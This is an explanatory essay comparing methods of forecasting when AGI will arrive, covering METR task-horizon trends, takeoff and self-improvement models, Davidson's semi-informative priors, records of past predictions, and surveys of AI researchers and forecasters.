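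A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were new to each project, so the tasks took them longer than they would take an insider. On a small set of METR's own software changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An AI with a 16-hour horizon may therefore be doing what an experienced colleague does in one to three hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish them several times faster.

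Kwa and colleagues cite Cotra's report for a similar concept, but her effective horizon length concerns how a model learns, not what it can do once trained, so METR's 16-hour figure is not a valid input to her formula.

### Rival doubling times

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that growth had already sped up. A January estimate by METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

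Some of that speed-up came from a change of tasks. METR had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, and with the old suite the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

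In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and few are close to that length. When an AI succeeds on most of them, the estimate depends on a handful of results, and one faulty task can change it substantially. Long tasks are also the hardest to time, since every human attempt takes days.

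METR returned to the problem in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results. The test suite now includes much longer tasks, though the times people would take to do them are estimates. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model matched people on work that needs judgement.

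### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so AI needs about seven more doublings to reach that length (2<sup>7</sup> is 128). Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, also estimates the doubling time, using METR's results file for models since 2023.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Wait from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
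| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× | 3.9 years |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 7× | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17× | 1.7 years |

Starting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, the slow trend reaches a time horizon of one working year in early 2030, and the fast trend reaches it at the end of 2027. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach it in the spring of 2028. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the same target, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It stresses that its error bands reflect uncertainty from the choice of models but not from METR's tasks.

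The data don't show that AGI needs a horizon of a year. Kwa and colleagues chose a month, or 167 working hours, and estimated that AI would reach it around mid-2029. They chose a month because that is about when a new employee starts to be useful, and because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month would surpass humans at founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. Someone else could choose a career of 80,000 hours instead. Going from a month to a career takes nine doublings, which is 2.2 years at the fast rate and five at the slow one. The forecast therefore avoids the brain analogy but relies on another human quantity, the length of time over which people do important work, and the link between that quantity and AGI is a guess.

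The answer also depends on the kind of work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety group Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If that is right, AI can pass a 50% horizon of one working year on one kind of task long before anybody would call it AGI. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

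Extending the line to a one-year horizon also assumes that task difficulty keeps rising with task length as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks based on which AIs could do it. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

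There may be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond 30 hours. If a month-long project is mostly a series of week-long ones, AI could progress quickly from week-long projects to month-long ones. If it requires keeping a plan consistent while the goals change, progress could slow. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far. Their method does not use release dates, and it gives AI ability scores that rise almost exactly as METR's horizons do. The weak point of a forecast is its assumption about what the next seven doublings mean.

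### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend also means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model does not rely on that assumption. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. That research increases effective compute, and the richer economy can also spend more on compute, so AI can do still more tasks.

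Davidson's main inputs are how much effective compute it would take to automate every cognitive task, how much less it would take to automate the first fifth of them, how well AI labour can replace people on the rest, and how quickly research gets harder. His best guess was that going from a fifth of tasks to all of them would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute. At his starting growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take ten years, but his median was about three because automation speeds up AI progress. The model's median date for full automation was around 2040.

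Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) puts a similar loop inside a standard model of economic growth. Effective compute determines how much of the economy AI can automate, and investors decide how much to spend on chips and research by weighing future returns. Users set the effective compute needed for full automation, and the model calculates the resulting investment, wages and growth. It is therefore more useful for working out the consequences of an assumed threshold than for forecasting when full automation will happen, and it does not provide its own median date.

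The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, focuses on research inside AI companies. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute needed for this from METR's time horizons. In the model, AI then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill called research taste, and eventually outperforms human researchers. Limited compute for experiments slows this progress.

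In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The revision came partly from the switch to METR's enlarged task suite, which had shortened the doubling time from 109 to 89 days. The forecasts shortened slightly in the summer update, and by the autumn update described earlier, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

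The required horizon is a matter of judgement here too. One of the model's authors, from the AI Futures Project, wrote that Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs only a horizon long enough for its abilities to keep growing faster than the length of the tasks it faces. He did not feel he fully understood this argument. He guessed that the biggest other reason they disagree about the milestone was a ["pure vibes-level difference"]: Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead there in 2027 or 2028, while he feels it will take longer.

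### The dispute over the curve

The best-known criticism of these models concerns an earlier one, which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. The physicist who blogs as titotal objected that its authors had chosen the shape of the curve in advance. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d days, the total for infinitely many doublings is:

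d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + ...) = 10d

If the first doubling takes 89 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 890 days, or 2.4 years. The formula does not include the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage 16-hour tasks. The measured horizon therefore has almost no influence on the forecast date. Titotal also showed that several different curves fit METR's points about equally well and then diverge widely.

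Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected mistakes, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an unlimited horizon, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than an exponential. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. Lifland also argued that forecasts like this always depend on judgement, and that an explicit model lets others see where judgement was used.

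His argument makes it likely that the curve eventually bends upwards, but gives no reason for it to bend now or for each doubling to be 10% shorter. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. The faster growth since 2024 is some evidence for acceleration, though a single switch from one exponential to a steeper one would look much the same. METR also considered an S-shaped curve that levels off, but noted that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Titotal's objection still applies to the part of the forecast that matters most. The AI Futures Model lets users choose whether successive doublings get easier, and the data do not yet show which setting is right.

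### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

If AI is already speeding up its own development, the takeoff models can rely on measurements instead of assumptions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In their model it would if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

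- **The return to research,** or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises, in per cent, when research effort rises by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The response of AI ability to better algorithms.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
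- **The response of research to AI ability,** or how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. Almost nobody has measured this.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. An initial 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%, so the loop more than doubles the effect of outside improvements but does not sustain itself.

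The inputs are too uncertain to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research becomes 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop passes it. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point. Any recent change is also lost in the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, it would have been 15% per point, right at the original threshold.

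Even a loop that passes the threshold could stop. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast, so a burst of such improvements must end unless AI also helps with the parts of research that limit progress. AI might also become much better at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code, without gaining the wider abilities that AGI requires. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, additional automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

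Companies' own measures show AI doing more of their work, though most are hard to turn into a rate of progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Lines of code and compute are inputs, and neither measures how much faster the next model arrived.

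METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress directly in a study inside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study concluded, with wide uncertainty, that AI abilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. He concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The stronger case for acceleration depends on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted the study's analysis of bottlenecks.

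A doubling of speed is strong evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In the simple model above, a product of only 0.5 would double the pace of algorithmic progress, and the pace would then hold steady. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop. A loop can also become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Companies that adopt one another's improvements can form such a loop together even if none of them has one alone.

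In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite lesson from work inside AI companies. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes this gap, which he says is widening, to benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a program can score.

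OpenAI's success rates at first seem to contradict him. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these percentages puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours by the autumn, a doubling every five or six months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. But the calculation shows how agents can get much better at long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable as before on short ones.

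On either measure, the horizon in real work is far shorter than the working week that METR's newest tasks suggest. Success also varied by task, with the agents completing 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for serving models. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people. One thought he was better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

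## Forecasts from base rates and from the record of past predictions

The forecasts so far all depend on some account of how AI works or how fast it improves. A forecaster can instead use only the facts that people have been trying to build AGI for decades and have not yet succeeded. Davidson (2021) worked out this approach in detail in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, two years before his takeoff model. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that usually marks the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much compute the field has used, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI by a given date. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is stricter than a definition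 that requires only "most" work.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, even after three days. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then:

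(N + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

Applying the rule to AGI means counting each year of research as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which equals 65/81. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

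In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule ignores how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year, so its early estimates are far too high, and this makes its later estimates too high as well. The early estimates also depend on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

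### Semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the specific evidence. Davidson calls his priors semi-informative because they use a little information about how long comparable projects take. His main change was to replace Laplace's 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research succeeds. The forecaster also chooses a start date, a definition of a trial, and how strongly each failure lowers the estimate. If the forecaster keeps Laplace's value for that last setting and the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n).

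In Davidson's central case with calendar years as trials, research starts in 1956 and the first-trial probability is 1/300. Someone with this prior would have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of work. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of another 16 such years is 363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379, or 363/379, which is 95.8%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

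The 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Researchers' long record of failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off if nobody should have expected quick success. A forecaster needs a first-trial probability of 1/1000 to get a probability of AGI by 2036 as low as 1.5%, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

### Reference classes and units of trial

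Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from several reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way. The last column shows the result of the calculation above for each estimate.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
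| The same class: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. It includes 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he also made a conservative estimate. The data are best for the conjectures, though these probably have the least in common with AGI. The estimate for transformative inventions assumes that there have been only two. Davidson thought all these arguments were fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

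The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but only by counting a year of ancient history as equal to a year of modern research. Weighting each year by its population, economic growth or technological progress gives 4 to 5%.

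Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for research in general, so AI trials were accumulating unusually fast. His central estimate with this definition was 8%. He then defined a trial as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run, so that a tenfold increase contains 231 trials. His central estimate rose to 15%, partly because he gave more weight to a late start date.

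In Davidson's cautious projection, the largest run would use about 2,000 times as much compute in 2036 as in 2020. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI later estimated, it had already grown about 600-fold by 2025. If compute is the right unit for counting trials, developers are completing trials much faster than that projection assumed. But choosing compute as the unit assumes that compute drives progress, so the forecast is no longer independent of assumptions about how AI works.

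For his overall estimate, Davidson gave equal initial weight to the three units and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure was 1% with pessimistic settings and 18% with optimistic ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the probability by 2050 at about 11%, compared with 46% in Cotra's model.

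One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because nobody can identify a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone assign it a sensible probability. A constant chance of success each year is also unrealistic, since AGI was surely more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete ten steps in order. Its probabilities were much lower in the early decades, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The two models end up close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and only one might be left. This result answers the objection to a constant yearly chance, but choosing the first-trial probability is still largely a matter of judgement.

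### The record of past predictions

Earlier predictions of AI provide a different kind of base rate. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

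The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference. They had expected experts to do poorly, because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict AGI almost never do. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

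The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained with the agreement of both authors. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how people arrived at their dates. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who relied on intuition as well as non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

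| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ considerably, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The differences don't show which group is more accurate. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it, which would make AGI researchers optimistic regardless of the evidence.

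Armstrong still saw a cluster at 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but the sample may exaggerate it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and some biased entries, leaving 65 predictions. It found that people who made public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Someone with a striking date has more reason to announce it. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually early, yet most computer scientists in a 1970s survey did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala had counted that whole survey as one prediction.

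A cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead also doesn't prove that those predictions are wrong. Somebody who predicted in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2026 and 2035, which could still prove correct. Sarma and colleagues report that over the past five years, expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates. If forecasters always put AGI about 20 years ahead, their dates would instead have become a year later every year. The early failures, including Moravec's brain-based date, are a good reason to widen a forecast but a weaker reason to move its median later.

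### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also list everything that must happen before AGI arrives and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, did this for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Their target was AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

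| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
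| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They say the method could be unfair if it neglects alternative paths or fails to adjust later probabilities for earlier successes, but they believe they avoided both problems.

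An invented example shows how much the adjustment matters. Suppose ten steps each seem 80% likely. Multiplying 80% by itself ten times gives 11%. But suppose the steps share a cause: building AGI is either easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 65% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step still seems 80% likely on its own, but the chance that all ten succeed is:

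(0.95<sup>10</sup> + 0.65<sup>10</sup>) / 2 ≈ 31%

Early successes are evidence that the problem is easy, so after five of them the chance of a sixth is 91%. Multiplication gives the right answer only if the forecaster raises the later probabilities in this way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to do this, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. Even so, their 46% for chips and power looks low. Both that step and the cost step depend on how much compute AGI needs. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour, it probably needs little compute, and in that case they expect manufacturing to be easy.

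Some steps are also unnecessary for a less demanding target. AGI defined as a cognitive ability doesn't require robots or mass production, and it could exist before it became cheap. The first two steps alone have a combined probability of 24%, so the strict definition explains much of the gap between their estimate and other people's. Even the second step might be unnecessary, because a developer could train a slow learner once and then copy it.

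Progress in 2025 and 2026 has made the software steps look more likely. Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to current methods surpassing human-level ability. Models have since completed METR's week-long software tasks, though they still fall short on work that needs judgement. There is less evidence about fast learning, because the largest gains have come on tasks that a program can score.

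The cost step is the most doubtful of the ten. It rests on an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Matching one brain would take 100,000 H100 chips at full speed at the lower end of that range, but only one if Cotra's figure is right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction, and gave a 20% chance that the error is even larger. Models can already do a week of software work, which is some evidence that AGI needs much less computation than they estimated, though software is only part of what AGI must do.

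The evidence has changed the probabilities of the other steps less. Three years without a derailment would raise the combined probability of the last five steps from 38% to 44% if the risk were spread evenly up to 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation and war to become more likely as AGI approaches, so the increase should be smaller.

For example, someone might now put the first three steps at 90%, 70% and 60%, which multiply to 38%. Leaving the other seven steps unchanged gives an overall probability of about 4%, ten times the original estimate. Most of the remaining doubt therefore concerns robots, factories and political events rather than AI's cognitive abilities.

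### What base rates are good for

A base rate is most useful when a forecaster has little other evidence. Starting from one means comparing AGI with other ambitious projects before considering the details of AI. It also counts against dismissing AGI merely because past attempts failed, or expecting it within a few years merely because many people are working on it. Davidson's range of 1 to 18% was a sensible starting point for the person in isolation.

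Davidson notes that the method is of little use when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. For example, a forecaster doesn't need a base rate for the next iPhone's release if the date is public. AGI has no announced date, but forecasters can now measure some of the progress towards it, even if they disagree about how much remains.

Leaving out that progress would make the person in isolation more doubtful over a period when somebody following the field had good reason to become less so. If AGI does not arrive by 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, because the model counts five more years of failure and fewer years remain. But METR's time horizon kept doubling throughout those five years. If the measured progress is 20 times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that does not, it raises the 4.6% to about 49%. If it is only twice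 as likely, the estimate stays below 10%.

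## Surveys and forecasting panels, and why their members disagree

A forecaster can also ask people who build AI, or people with a good record of prediction, when they expect AGI. They may know things that base rates and compute estimates don't include. But their answers differ by decades, and a survey's median doesn't show who answered, which question they answered or why they disagreed.

### Four rounds of asking AI researchers

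The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led its survey four times, each time writing to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Other respondents instead answer a question about full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

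| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and a later analysis moved it by a year. The 2023 results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The last round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the public release of o3 and every later model.

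Some respondents name the year by which HLMI has a given chance of arriving, and others state the chance that it arrives by a given year. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The average curve is very wide. In 2023 it gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance only by 2110, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

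Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. About three-quarters of the drop came after the 2022 round, and the largest drop was between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT appeared. If researchers had made full use of the evidence they had, nobody could have predicted which way their forecasts would move in the next round. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that they were adjusting too slowly. This is weak evidence of slow adjustment, though, because the two large moves both followed the same burst of surprising progress.

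Low response rates may also bias the surveys. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the previous survey, which had a 15% response rate, and would have answered differently. The effect could be large. At a 10% response rate, if half of respondents expected HLMI by 2042 but only a third of nonrespondents did, the share among everyone invited would be about 35%.

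Grace's team compared response rates in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The response-rate comparison could only cover characteristics the team could observe, so it can't show whether people with the same job and record but different opinions about AI were equally likely to reply.

Portfolio reports that the latest sample is also likely to under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers see unreleased models and tend to expect AGI sooner than academics do, so the survey's dates are probably too late.

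### A standing panel, a tournament and a platform

The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and the institute puts the same questions to a group of superforecasters. In spring 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100.

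*Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030, not how likely each outcome was.

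The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that 10% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 40% chance that 42.5% will. The expected share is 23%, yet the expert sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". The panel's AGI forecast doesn't have this problem, because it estimates the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists.

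The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of prices and spending gave such late dates in Cotra's model, also collected forecasts of economic growth and AGI. Its participants worked from June to October 2022, finishing a month before the release of ChatGPT. The median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that yearly economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100, and the median expert gave 19%, according to Hadshar. But the superforecasters also thought AGI was about 75% likely by 2100, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge of whether it existed. Most of them evidently expected growth to stay within its historical range even with highly capable machines, so their low figure for growth was a forecast about the economy more than about AI.

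By 2026 the institute's superforecasters were giving a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts. The questions and participants had changed since 2022, so the figures don't measure how far anyone's forecast moved. But forecasters with good general records no longer give later dates than the experts.

Anyone can forecast on the platform Metaculus and revise at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for AGI fell from 50 years away to five as of 2025, even for a question that requires robotics, which implies a date of around 2030. In July 2026 the median for its "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032, a couple of years later. The median for "weakly general AI", which has easier conditions, was August 2028. Continuous updating makes Metaculus more current than a survey that takes 21 months to publish, but its participants are self-selected.

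### How much of the disagreement is wording?

In 2023, the forecast date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. This order is strange because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition on AI Impacts' wiki concerns machines that people *could* build. The commentary *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests that respondents may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. That would explain a late date, but it would also mean they were answering a question about adoption. Grace and her colleagues say the reason for the gap is unclear.

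AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI. Most of the 69-year gap between their forecasts must come from how people responded to the questions. Perhaps "every task" suggests a general kind of ability, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, plumbers and the hardest job they can imagine.

AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 survey treats the two questions as being about the same event and pools the answers. The pooled median is 2073, which is 26 years later than the headline date for HLMI. The reanalysis also replaces the average of respondents' probabilities with their median, which matters most for early dates. If three people give chances of 90%, 20% and 10% for arrival by some year, the median is 20%, but the one confident person raises the average to 40%. Together, the two changes move the date with a 20% chance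 from 2031 to 2048.

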